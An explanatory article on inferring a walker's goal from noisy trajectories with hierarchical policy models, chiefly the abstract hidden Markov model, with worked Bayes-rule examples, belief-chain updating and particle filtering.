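# Inferring goals from observed movement with hierarchical policy models

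## The observer's problem and the ideas needed to state it

Plan recognition is the problem of working out an agent's plan, including its sub-plans, from the agent's actions or their effects. The agent may be a person, a vehicle or a robot. Here the evidence is a trajectory, the sequence of positions an agent passes through, or a noisy record of it from a camera or GPS receiver. For example, a person crosses a lobby, passes the lifts and turns down a corridor, and an observer wants to know where that person is going and by what stages. Hierarchical policy models explain such a walk with layers of rules. A rule for leaving the building calls on rules for crossing a wing, which call on rules for crossing a single room. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2011; first published in 2002) turned this idea into a probability model that an observer can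 update while the person is still walking.

Goal recognition is a narrower task than plan recognition. The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and infers which of them the agent is pursuing. Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, describe it as an offshoot of plan recognition that has since become a subject of its own. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the output as a ranking of the candidates or a probability for each. In navigation, according to *Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, goal recognition yields only a destination, while plan recognition also yields the ordered movements that lead to it. Activity recognition is a lower-level task than either, and it assigns labels such as "turning left" to raw sensor data.

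*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) explicitly states the assumption behind the list of candidates, which is that exactly one goal in it is correct and the recogniser does not know which. Someone pacing a corridor during a phone call is not heading for any exit, but a recogniser whose candidates are all exits will still divide all its probability among them.

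Movement also differs from the evidence used in much of this literature. Classical goal recognition typically assumes, as *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* notes, that the observer receives named actions, some of which may be missing. A camera supplies only positions, so the observer has to infer the actions from their effects before, or while, inferring the plan behind them.

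### What the agent knows about the observer

Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) distinguished keyhole recognition from intended recognition. The field still uses this distinction, and Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991) builds on it. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches unnoticed while the agent goes about its task. In intended recognition, the agent arranges its actions so that the observer will understand them. Intended recognition supports stronger inferences, because the agent chose its actions for what they would convey. Similarly, a reader can infer more from a gun mentioned in a story than from one found in a real attic, because the author probably had a reason to include it.

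The vast majority of methods are for the keyhole case, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) also includes in this category agents who know about the observer but do not care, such as most people who walk past an office camera every morning.

Agents who care about being observed may help the observer or resist. Planning researchers call a plan legible when an observer can easily infer the goal from it, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) allows for observers who miss some of the actions. An agent who resists does not fit the old two-way division well, because it knows about the observer and wants to be misread. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) treats the observer of such an agent as a goal recogniser. It finds classical recognisers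 poorly equipped for this role because they assume near-optimal behaviour and usually reason about a single episode, so they do not learn from earlier encounters with the same opponent. An agent may also face a friend and an adversary at once. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), it plans one course of action whose observations convey its goal to the friend and leave the adversary with several possible goals.

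Bui and colleagues' model belongs to the keyhole tradition. It does not represent what the agent thinks about being watched, so a detour taken to mislead a camera counts in the model as evidence that the person may be going somewhere else.

### From lists of plans to probabilities

Work on plan recognition began in the late 1970s, but *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986), by Henry Kautz and James Allen, established its framework. They treated recognition as finding the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action. A small example in Kautz's later account of the theory shows how the method works and where it goes wrong. The only possible plans are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a cheque involves only going to a bank.

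Suppose the observer sees someone get a gun. The observer cannot deduce the person's plan from this, because "hunters get guns" does not imply that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz therefore assumes that the list of plans is complete, so every observed action must be a step in one of them. The person must then be hunting or robbing a bank. If the person next goes to a bank, the remaining explanations are a single robbery, or a hunting trip and a separate errand to cash a cheque. Kautz also prefers the explanation with the fewest plans, so the observer concludes that the person is robbing the bank.

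The theory cannot take into account how common bank robbers are compared with hunters who need cash, which most people would want to know. It also cannot choose between two explanations that contain the same number of plans. *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013, dating from 1995) illustrates the difficulty with a case from Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman, in which Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He may be taking a trip or planning to bomb a plane, and counting plans does not separate the two. Kautz conceded the point in 1991, saying that a major strength of probabilistic methods is that they can represent some plans as more likely than others from the start.

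In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991), Charniak and Goldman used a store of general facts to construct a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on its direct causes. They then evaluated the network to find the most probable plans. By this method, Jack is probably taking a trip, because far more people take trips than carry out the alternative plan.

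Later work in the 1990s added two kinds of evidence, the first of which was context. If the observer learns that Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation, the bombing becomes more plausible before he does anything further. Pynadath and Wellman insisted that circumstances affect a plan only through the agent's beliefs about them. A diplomat on the flight does not affect Jack's planning if Jack does not know the diplomat is there. Likewise, a locked door does not affect the plan of someone walking towards it who believes it is open.

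The other was time. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; written in 1999) gives the example of a space station operator who opens a panel and starts a generator. Those steps fit a plan to produce more power and a plan to produce more oxygen equally well. But the oxygen plan ends with starting the oxygen unit, so if the operator moves on to other things without starting it, the power plan becomes more likely. Earlier systems could not draw this inference because they had no way to represent an action that had not happened yet. Someone observing movement gets such evidence whenever a person walks past a turning.

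A 1994 example in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) applies this updating to movement. One soldier watches another carry out a reconnaissance drill in which the two take turns moving and keeping watch. The observer adds each action to a belief network as it occurs. When the partner leaves the expected route and moves into foliage, the network gives a probability of 0.51 that a goal of hiding is active and 0.46 that the partner has already achieved it. It also gives a probability of 0.64 that the partner has detected an enemy, something the observer did not see.

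### Bayes' rule at a building with two exits

Bayes' rule determines how much each piece of evidence should change an observer's beliefs. Suppose an office has a front door and a car-park door, and three in four people leave by the front. The observer's prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing any evidence, should then be 3 to 1 on the front door.

Someone now turns into the east corridor. Of the people bound for the front door, one in five goes that way, perhaps to return a mug. Of the people bound for the car park, four in five do. These two figures are likelihoods: a likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observations that were made. With F for the front door, C for the car park and o for the observation, the rule in odds form is

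Pr(F | o) / Pr(C | o) = Pr(F) / Pr(C) × Pr(o | F) / Pr(o | C).

The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 1 by one quarter gives odds of 3 to 4, so the probability of the front door drops from 75 per cent to about 43 per cent.

The person next walks past the last turning that leads back to the front. Among people already in the east corridor, one in ten of those heading for the front door does this, compared with nine in ten of those heading for the car park. The likelihood ratio is one ninth, so the odds on the front door become 1 to 12 and its probability falls to about 8 per cent. With more than two exits, the observer multiplies each exit's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one.

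A strong prior can outweigh the sightings. In a building where 99 people in 100 use the front door, the front door still has a probability of 73 per cent after the same two sightings. The likelihoods matter only through their ratio. If half of each group stops at the water cooler, the observer learns nothing about the exit from seeing someone stop there. If the walk is very unlikely under both hypotheses, with a probability of one in a million under one and nine in a million under the other, the rule still shifts the odds by the same factor of nine as before. Because the rule only compares the explanations on the list, its result doesn't reveal when all of them are bad.

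### States, policies and what the observer cannot see

To compute likelihoods for a whole trajectory, the observer needs a model of how people move. The usual starting point is the Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment; for a person in a building, it may be just a position. An action is something the agent can do in a given state, such as stepping north. For each state and action, the process gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

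A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action the agent may take there. Once the policy is fixed, the actions can drop out of the account and only a chain of states remains:

Pr(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(s, a) × T(s, a, s′),

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. If a person at a junction tries the left-hand door with probability 0.8, and the door opens nine times in ten, the chance of being in the left-hand room a moment later is 0.72, provided nothing else leads there.

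A Markov decision process normally includes a reward function, a score that the agent tries to maximise, and planning means finding the policy that earns the highest score. Bui and colleagues deliberately left the reward out so that the model could follow any behaviour, good or bad, and the observer would not have to assume that people take sensible routes. This omission limits what the model can show about intent. A policy describes what a person tends to do in each place, but without a reward function, the model represents what the person wants only through the places where the policy may stop.

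A hidden Markov model has a chain of states that the observer does not see. Each state produces an observation with some probability, as when a person in the corridor triggers the corridor sensor nine times in ten. The belief state is the observer's current probability distribution over everything hidden, given the observations so far, and keeping it up to date is called filtering.

Each round of filtering has two steps, prediction and correction. Suppose the observer is 90 per cent sure that someone is in the lobby and gives 10 per cent to the corridor. In one time step, people in the lobby enter the corridor with probability 0.3, and people in the corridor stay there with probability 0.8. The observer first predicts that the person will be in the corridor with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. Then the corridor sensor fires, which it does with probability 0.9 if the person is in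 the corridor and 0.2 if the person is in the lobby. Using Bayes' rule, the observer raises the probability of the corridor to about 71 per cent. The observer can now discard the sensor reading, because the belief state contains all the information from it that is relevant to the future.

A belief state covers only the present, which makes long observation possible. Pynadath and Wellman (2013), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, a paper from 2000, point out that an observer of motorway traffic collects positions for many minutes or even hours, and that a network that includes every sighting eventually grows too large to evaluate. To recognise plans with a belief state, the observer includes the agent's current policy among the hidden variables. The same two steps then give a running probability for each policy.

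Bui and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty that such a model must handle. First, a plan leaves some details open, so two people leaving by the same exit may cross different rooms, and the same person may vary from day to day. Second, actions can fail, as when a door sticks or a crowd pushes someone sideways. Third, the observer's sensors miss people or put them in the wrong place. The first two would remain even with perfect sensors, because they come from the agent and its world.

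### Why a hierarchy suits buildings and cities

Space is already organised in layers. Positions group into rooms and corridors, which group into floors and buildings; in a city, streets group into districts. Traffic between neighbouring regions passes through a few doors or junctions, so a policy for crossing a room can depend only on which door the person will leave by, not on the rest of the building. The same policy can then be used in many journeys. Someone going to the canteen and someone going to the car park may both need to cross the hall from the west door to the east door, and the modeller has to describe that crossing only once.

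Driving has a similar structure. In Pynadath and Wellman's traffic model, overtaking consists of a move to one side and a move back, each made up of small shifts across the road. A driver can abandon a lane change halfway if the slow car in front moves away. An observer who recognises only the small shifts, and not the overtaking they belong to, will keep being surprised by what follows, such as the return to the original lane.

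The layers also supply memory. Each policy in the hierarchy depends only on the present state, but Bui and colleagues show that the resulting trajectory generally isn't Markov when there are two or more levels. Two people may stand on the same spot in the hall, one crossing to the east door and the other to the north door, and their next steps will differ. A model that tracks only positions has to average over the two people, but one that also tracks the current crossing can use the steps that brought each person to that spot.

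## A simulated building of eight rooms

Bui and colleagues explain their abstract hidden Markov model (AHMM) with an invented building. It has eight rooms, each a grid of 5 by 5 cells, so a person inside can be in any of 200 cells. Neighbouring rooms share a door in the middle of their common wall. The building has four entrances, labelled north, west, south and east, and a door in its centre joins the north wing to the south wing. At each time step the person can move one cell in any of four directions unless a wall is in the way.

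An observer of this building must infer at once which exit the person will finally use, which exit they will take from the current wing before that, and which door they will take from the current room first. The model has a policy for each possible answer: four for the building, three for each wing and four for each room, or 42 in total.

Bui and colleagues chose the probabilities in these policies by hand and used them to generate walks. They then blurred each walk, so that the reported position could be any of the eight cells around the true one, and gave their recogniser the blurred track along with the policies that had produced the walk. This kind of simulation can test whether the calculation works, but not whether people walk through buildings this way.

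### Policies that call other policies

The basic unit of the model is the local policy, a rule for behaving in one part of the world until the behaviour stops. Bui and colleagues write it as ⟨S, D, β, σ⟩:

- S is the set of applicable states, where the policy can start and run.
- D is the set of destination states, where it may stop.
- β gives each destination state d a stopping probability β(d), which is greater than 0 and at most 1.
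- σ is the selection function. In state s, the policy picks action a with probability σ(s, a).

The policy for leaving a room by its east door has the room's 25 cells as its applicable states. Its destination states are the cells just beyond all of the room's doors, because a person heading for the east door may still leave by the north one. The selection function mostly picks a step east, with some steps north or south to line the person up with the door.

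In this building every stopping probability is 1, because each policy stops as soon as the person leaves its region. The definition requires this for any destination state outside S, where the policy is undefined. Policies that can stop inside their own region can have lower stopping probabilities there. For example, someone looking for a free desk might settle at each one with probability 0.3 and otherwise keep looking.

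An abstract policy has the same four parts, except that its selection function picks other policies instead of single actions. Suppose the policy for leaving the south wing by the central door is running. Given the person's current cell, it picks a room policy, such as the one for the right-hand door. The room policy runs until it stops at some cell. If that cell is also a destination state of the wing policy, the wing policy stops there with its own stopping probability. Otherwise, the wing policy picks another room policy.

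An abstract policy may pick only policies that apply where the person is standing. This keeps the probability tables short, because only four of the building's 32 room policies are available from any one cell. Bui and colleagues also treat a single action as a policy that always stops after one time step, so the same definition works at every level.

A policy hierarchy is a sequence H = (Π₀, Π₁, …, Π_K). The set Π₀ contains the single actions, and each later set Π_k contains abstract policies that choose among the members of Π_{k−1}. The hierarchy for the eight-room building has K = 3, with rooms at level 1, wings at level 2 and the whole building at level 3. Running a top-level policy produces a sequence of states. If the observer receives only a noisy observation o of each state s, with probability Pr(o | s), the whole process is an AHMM.

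Bui, Venkatesh and West give sample parameters for the building. Each of the four exits has a prior probability of 0.25. For a person at the west entrance who is going to leave by the east exit, the top-level policy picks the wing policy for the central door with probability 0.9 and the one for the south exit with probability 0.1. If it picks the central door, the wing policy picks the right-hand door of the room with probability 0.8 and the back door with probability 0.2. The person therefore sets off for the right-hand door on the way to the central door with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Heading for the south exit would take the person out of the building on the wrong side. The model allows this because a destination state is only a place where a policy may stop, whether or not the person meant to get there.

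A wing policy can stop only when the room policy beneath it stops, and the building policy can stop only when the wing policy does. Bui and colleagues also keep the top-level policy fixed for the whole walk, so the person in the model never changes their mind about the exit, although the observer can revise its estimate of that exit as evidence arrives. If someone remembers an umbrella halfway across a room and turns back, the model treats them as still crossing the room but taking some unlikely steps.

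### Dividing space into regions

The floor plan supplies most of this structure. Bui and colleagues use region-based decomposition, which starts with the whole building and divides it into wings and then into rooms. Each region has a periphery, the set of states that lie outside it but connect directly to a state inside:

Per(R) = {t not in R : some action can lead from a state in R to t}.

Since people can't walk through walls, the periphery of a room consists only of the cells just beyond its doors. For each room, the modeller writes policies whose applicable states are the room's cells and whose destination states are its periphery. The modeller does the same for each wing, but wing policies must work by selecting room policies. The building policies work by selecting wing policies.

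In a building this small, the hierarchy saves no work at the level of single steps. A flat model, without the hierarchy, needs a table of step probabilities with an entry for each of four exits in each of 200 cells, or 800 entries. The hierarchical model has 32 room policies covering 25 cells each, which also makes 800 entries, and it needs more for the choices of doors and wing exits. The hierarchy saves work as the number of exits grows. With 14 exits, the flat model needs 2,800 entries, while the room policies still need 800. If the rooms are alike, the modeller can also write the four policies for one room and copy them to the others.

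The observer can also use the regions to work out when policies begin and end. The rooms cover the building without overlapping, so a person who steps through a doorway ends one room policy and starts another. An observer who knew every position exactly could read these times from the trajectory. If the positions are blurred, the observer has to consider both the possibility that a person near a doorway has gone through it and the possibility that they haven't.

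People can also change their behaviour away from doorways, but all the room policies in this building are for leaving a room. A person who walks to the middle of a room and sits down fits none of them, unless the modeller adds a policy that can stop there.

### What the model owes to planning research

Bui and colleagues took the policy hierarchy from researchers who wanted to reduce the computation needed for planning. The time needed to find the best policy for a Markov decision process grows quickly with the number of states, and a realistic problem can have far too many. Forestier and Varaiya (1978) offered an early answer from control engineering in *Multilayer control of large Markov chains*. They considered an industrial plant with many states and gave it two controllers. A regulator runs the plant from moment to moment, and a supervisor resets the regulator when the plant reaches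 an extreme state. This is close to a two-level hierarchy in which the supervisor picks a lower-level policy, lets it run until the plant reaches a boundary, and then picks again.

Dean and Lin (1995) applied the idea to regions in *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains*. Their algorithms accept any division of the state space, treat each part as a separate small planning problem, and combine the local solutions into a global one. Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013) worked with a maze of eleven rooms in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, a paper from 1998. A planner that commits to a ready-made local policy for crossing each room makes decisions only at the boundaries between rooms. Hauskrecht and colleagues therefore built a smaller planning problem with only the boundary cells.

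The abstract policy comes from the work of Richard Sutton and his collaborators in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) call it an option in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and it stops once the door is open. Options can be more flexible than AHMM policies. For instance, an option can stop after a set period, which an AHMM policy can't do because its stopping probability depends only on the current state.

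Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each move went in the intended direction two times in three, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. They gave the planner two options per room, one for walking to each hallway, and placed the goal in a hallway. The planner then calculated the reward it could expect from each cell. With single steps, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of calculation, but with the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

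Sutton and colleagues then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, because they lead only to hallways, so the researchers combined them with single steps. An observer with only door policies has the same difficulty with the person who sits down. This is harder to fix, because the observer needs to know in advance which places in the room people might want to reach.

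*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey first published in 1999, found little computational benefit so far from using these hierarchies in planning, except where someone could supply good regions and local policies by hand. This seriously limits their use in a general-purpose planner, but it is much less of a problem for an observer of movement in a building, because the architect has already laid out the regions.

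*On the Recognition of Abstract Markov Policies* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2000) also raised the open question of whether a structure designed to help a planner would help someone observing the planner. More levels give the observer more hidden variables to track, and the computation needed to track them naively grows exponentially with the number of levels. Much of the later AHMM paper is about avoiding that growth.

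Reinforcement learning researchers still combine the same parts. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (2026) describes an agent with an upper-level policy that selects a goal and a lower-level policy that picks actions and decides when to stop, and represents the two as a hierarchical hidden Markov model. It emphasizes that a selected goal persists over time rather than being redrawn at every step. This persistence also matters a great deal to an observer, as the example below shows.

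### Why the model has no reward

Bui and colleagues kept the planners' hierarchy but dropped the reward, and therefore any notion of an optimal policy. They accept that an observer could learn something about a person's rewards from the person's behaviour, but chose not to attempt it.

This choice removes one of the planners' main problems. Hauskrecht and colleagues point out that a planner limited to ready-made room crossings may miss the best route, and they spend much of their paper on generating crossings that are good enough. An observer doesn't need to find the best route, but does need policies that cover the routes people take. If an employee always goes the long way round to pass the coffee machine, the model can account for this as long as some policy gives that route a reasonable probability. If no policy allows for a route, the model can't explain a person who takes it, however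 sensible the route may be.

The drawback is that someone has to fill in the AHMM's selection functions by hand, as in the simulation, or estimate them from records of earlier walks. By contrast, a planner that gains ten points for reaching the east exit and loses one for each step can calculate a policy from those values, and can calculate a new one if someone locks the central door. The AHMM has no such values, so after the door is locked, the old table still gives it a probability of 0.9.

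Rewards would also let the model represent a change of mind. Sutton and colleagues allow an agent to abandon an option partway through. At each step, the agent compares the reward it expects from continuing with the reward it expects from switching, and switches if that is better. The AHMM contains neither of these expected rewards. A modeller could add a probability of stopping partway across a room, but this would describe how often people turn back without explaining why.

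The policy "leave by the east exit" concerns the east exit only because the modeller filled its tables with steps and doors that tend to lead there. Naming it "policy 3" would not change the calculations. A high probability for this policy means that the person is moving as the modeller expects people leaving by the east exit to move. Concluding that the person wants to get there requires a further assumption.

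### Two people on the same cell

With only one level of policies above the actions, the observer needs only the current cell to predict the next one. With two or more levels, people on the same cell may be following different room policies and so take different next steps, as in the earlier case of two people crossing a hall.

A constructed example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a room has a north door and a west door, and the observer thinks a person inside is equally likely to be heading for either. Anywhere in the room, the person steps north with probability 0.7 under the north-door policy and 0.2 under the west-door policy. The observer sees each step exactly.

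Suppose two people are on the same cell after one step each. The first stepped north, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this person is following the north-door policy is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. The probability that the next step is also north is then 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.59. The second person took some other step, so the probability of the north-door policy is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or about 0.27, and the probability that the next step is north is about 0.34. A model that used only the current cell would give both people the same forecast.

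In Hauskrecht and colleagues' planning model, the only missing information is where the agent entered the room. A fixed rule assigns one local policy to each entrance, so anyone who knows the entrance knows the policy. An observer of people can't infer the policy from the entrance alone. Two people may enter by the same door and cross to different ones, either because they are going to different exits or because the same wing policy produced different choices on the two occasions. The steps inside the room are therefore informative even when the observer knows which door the person used.

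The Markov property returns on a coarser time scale, where crossing a room counts as one step. Bui and colleagues credit Forestier and Varaiya with showing that, in a two-level hierarchy, the sequence of states at which lower-level policies stop is Markov. For a building with only rooms and exits, this means that an observer who knew the person's final exit could forecast the next doorway from the most recent one, and earlier doorways would not improve the forecast.

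### What a step reveals about the exit

The same constructed room also shows how well the observer can infer the person's exit. Suppose the building has a west exit and an east exit, equally likely at the start, and the model has no level for wings. In this room, the policy for the west exit picks the west door with probability 0.8 and the north door with 0.2. The policy for the east exit picks the west door with probability 0.1 and the north door with 0.9. The step probabilities are the same as before.

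To find the probability of a northward step for each exit, the observer averages over the two doors:

Pr(step north | West) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30

Pr(step north | East) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65.

Since the exits started out equally likely, one northward step gives the east exit a probability of 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.30), or 0.68.

For the second step, it is tempting to multiply by the same two numbers again. This would be a mistake, because it treats the person as choosing a door afresh at every step. In the model the person chooses a door once, on entering the room, and keeps to it. The observer therefore has to calculate the probability of both steps under each door and then average:

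Pr(two steps north | West) = 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.130

Pr(two steps north | East) = 0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.445.

The probability of the east exit is now 0.445 / 0.575, or 0.77. The table compares the correct calculation with the mistaken one.

| Northward steps in a row | Probability of the east exit | If the person chose a door afresh at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
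| 2 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

A room five cells deep has space for only four northward steps, but even in an endless room the correct probability of the east exit would never pass 0.82. Steps are evidence about the exit only because they are evidence about the door, and at most they can make the observer certain that the person is following the north-door policy. People bound for the east exit choose that door with probability 0.9 and people bound for the west exit with probability 0.2, so the odds on the east exit can't rise above 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.82. The probability can't fall below 0.11 either, because if the observer is certain that the person is following the west-door policy, the odds on the east exit are 0.1 to 0.8.

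In general, for any sequence of steps inside the room,

Pr(steps | exit) = Σ Pr(door | exit) × Pr(steps | door),

where the sum runs over the doors. The exit appears only in the first factor. However long the observer watches, and however good the cameras are, the evidence from this room can't separate the two exits by more than the choice of door does. Bui and colleagues prove a general result about the separation between levels, and their method of calculation relies on it.

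Ignoring the ceiling would make an observer badly overconfident. Four steps towards the north door are strong evidence about the door but only moderate evidence about the exit, yet the calculation that ignores the ceiling gives the east exit a probability of 0.96. Walking out through the north door would not change the ceiling for this room, since that too is evidence about the door.

The person's choice of door in the next room gives the observer new evidence about the exit. If the probabilities there are the same and the person again heads for the door that east-bound people prefer, the odds can reach 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95. The observer can therefore identify the exit by watching the person walk through many rooms, but not by watching them for a long time in one room.

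The eight-room building also has a level of wings between the rooms and the exits. Steps are evidence about the room door, room doors are evidence about the wing exit, and wing exits are evidence about the building exit, with a limit on how strong the evidence can be at each stage. A person who enters at the west entrance has to go through the central door to reach either the north or the east exit. If people bound for those two exits pick the central door equally often, nothing the person does before reaching it changes the relative odds of the two exits.

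## Computing the probabilities from noisy sightings

An observer of the eight-room building can't keep separate running estimates for the exit, the wing exit and the room door, because each is evidence about the others. For example, someone who is probably heading for the central door is less likely to be leaving by the south exit.

The direct solution is a single table with an entry for every combination of hidden values. In the AHMM with K levels of policies, the belief state covers K + 3 variables: the K policies, the current action, the current cell, and the highest level at which a policy has just ended. The eight-room building has only 48 combinations of policies for each cell, which a computer can easily handle. But ten levels with four policies each give 4¹⁰ combinations, just over a million, for every cell, and an eleventh level multiplies that by four. Bui and colleagues therefore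 describe the cost of exact updating as exponential in K.

Researchers working on closely related models found a trade-off between computing time that grows quickly with the length of the sequence and computing time that grows quickly with the number of levels. The original exact method for hierarchical hidden Markov models takes time proportional to the cube of the sequence's length, so a walk twice as long takes eight times as much work. Murphy and Paskin (2001), in *Linear-time inference in Hierarchical HMMs*, reduced this to time proportional to the length, but Tran, Phung and colleagues (2014) point out in *MCMC for Hierarchical Semi-Markov Conditional Random Fields* that the time then grows exponentially with the number of levels. An observer of a live walk can't use the cubic method, because the sequence keeps getting longer.

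### Policies, ending flags and positions

To find a cheaper method, Bui and colleagues write the AHMM as a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a Bayesian network that repeats the same group of variables at every time step, with links from each step to the next. Each group contains:

- s, the cell the person is in;
- π_k, the current policy at level k, where π_0 is the current action;
- e_k, a flag that is true if the policy at level k ends at this step.

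The observer sees none of these. The sighting o depends only on s.

A policy can end only if the one below it ends, so e_k is false whenever e_{k−1} is false. If e_{k−1} is true, the probability that e_k is true is π_k's stopping probability in the current cell. Since actions end at every step and the top-level policy lasts for the whole walk, the flags form a run of trues followed by a run of falses. They can therefore be described by a single number l, the highest level at which a policy has ended.

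The flags also determine which policies carry over to the next step and which the level above must replace. Suppose someone leaving by the north exit steps through the central door. Both the room policy and the wing policy end, so l is 2. The building policy picks a new wing policy, which picks a new room policy, which picks the next step. The hierarchical controller in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* also has a finishing flag on its lower level and draws the new upper-level state before the new lower-level one.

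Some links in the network matter only for certain values of the flags. For example, while a room policy is still running, the wing policy has no direct effect on the room policy at the next step, because the room policy stays the same. If the observer knows every flag, many links can be removed, and each policy becomes a single node spanning its start to its end. If the observer also knows every cell, no loops remain, and exact calculation takes time proportional to the size of the network.

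### Why the upper levels are independent of the lower ones

Theorem 1 in Bui and colleagues' paper makes this simplification precise. Let τ_k be the time at which the current level-k policy started and b_k the cell where it started. Then

(π_{k+1}, …, π_K) ⊥ (s, π_0, …, π_{k−1}) | π_k, b_k, τ_k,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". An observer who knows the current room policy, and when and where it started, can learn nothing more about the wing policy or the exit from the person's present position in the room.

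This is because the upper levels affect the lower ones only by choosing π_k. Once the wing policy has picked "cross to the east door", the person's final exit has no effect on how they cross. That is why the steps in one room can reveal only a limited amount about the exit, as calculated earlier.

All three conditions are necessary. Suppose the observer knows that someone is crossing a hall to the east door, but did not see them enter. People bound for the north exit mostly enter this hall from the west, and people bound for the south exit mostly enter from the north. The person's position in the hall is then evidence about where they entered, and therefore about which exit they are heading for. An unknown starting time can have the same effect. If people bound for one exit usually reach the hall sooner, someone already far across it is more likely to be heading for that exit.

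Blurred sightings create this kind of uncertainty at every doorway. This uncertainty makes the variables depend on one another, so the observer can't simply split the big table into small ones.

### The belief chain

If the observer does know every past cell and every ending, Theorem 1 applies at all levels at once. The belief state then has the form of a chain, in which each variable is directly linked only to its neighbours:

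Pr(π_K, …, π_0, s) = Pr(π_K) × Pr(π_{K−1} | π_K) × … × Pr(π_0 | π_1) × Pr(s | π_0).

Bui and colleagues call this the belief chain. For ten levels with four policies each, the full table has just over a million entries, but the chain has only 148, with 4 for the top level and 16 for each of the nine links below it. The size of the chain grows as Kn², where n is the largest number of options at any level, such as the policies available in one place or the cells within one step.

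The earlier example of a room with a north door and a west door shows how the observer updates the chain. A person bound for the east exit picks the north door with probability 0.9, and a person bound for the west exit picks it with probability 0.2. The two exits start out equally likely, so the north door has an initial probability of 0.55. By Bayes' rule, the east exit has probability 0.818 if the person is heading for the north door and 0.111 if they are heading for the west door.

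A step north has probability 0.7 under the north-door policy and 0.2 under the other door's policy, so it raises the probability of the north door from 0.55 to 0.811. Because the person is still in the room, the probability of the east exit given each door stays the same, at 0.818 for the north door and 0.111 for the other. The overall probability of the east exit is now 0.811 × 0.818 + 0.189 × 0.111 = 0.684, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

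If that step also takes the person out of the room, the room policy ends. The observer keeps the new probability for the exit, discards the old doors and adds a link to the doors of the next room. If the selection probabilities there are the same, the probability of the next north door starts at 0.684 × 0.9 + 0.316 × 0.2 = 0.679, compared with 0.55 in the first room. The evidence from one room thus carries over to the next without the observer storing the steps.

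The work at each time step is proportional to l, since the links above the policies that have just ended don't change. Bui and colleagues assume that endings become exponentially rarer at higher levels, so the average work per update stays below a fixed limit however many levels there are. The assumption is reasonable for a building, where people cross several rooms for each wing they leave. It would be wrong for a hierarchy in which most policies call only one policy below them before ending, because policies at many levels would then end together.

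### Following many imagined walks

With blurred sightings, the observer doesn't know the past cells or endings. One way to handle this is a particle filter, which approximates the belief state with a set of weighted random samples. In its simplest form, each sample is a simulated walk complete with its policies. At every time step, the computer extends each walk at random according to the model, then multiplies the walk's weight by the probability of the new sighting given the walk's new position. The estimated probability of the east exit is the share of the total weight belonging to walks heading there.

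Kanazawa, Koller and Russell (2013, originally 1995) showed in *Stochastic simulation algorithms for dynamic probabilistic networks* that this simple version works badly over long periods. They give the example of a dot that wanders over a surface while an accurate sensor reports its position. The imagined dots also wander, but in different directions, and soon almost none are near the real one. In their work on traffic surveillance, the method produced many imaginary traffic scenes with almost no relation to what was happening on the road.

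They also tested the method on a small network in which every state ruled out one of the four possible sensor readings. With 25 samples, every sample had a weight of zero after 39 steps in all 50 test cases. Using more samples only delayed this by a few steps.

Kanazawa and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, evidence reversal, uses the new sighting to draw the next position as well as to weight it, so the imagined walks stay close to what the observer saw. The second, resampling, which they called "survival of the fittest", redraws the samples in proportion to their weights, so high-weight samples tend to be copied and low-weight ones dropped. With both remedies, the error stayed low over 50 steps, with no apparent growth.

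Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2013) prove in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, a paper from 2000, that without resampling the weights become more and more unequal over time. They report that typically one sample ends up with nearly all the weight after a few steps. But resampling reduces variety, since many of the surviving samples are copies of the same few ancestors.

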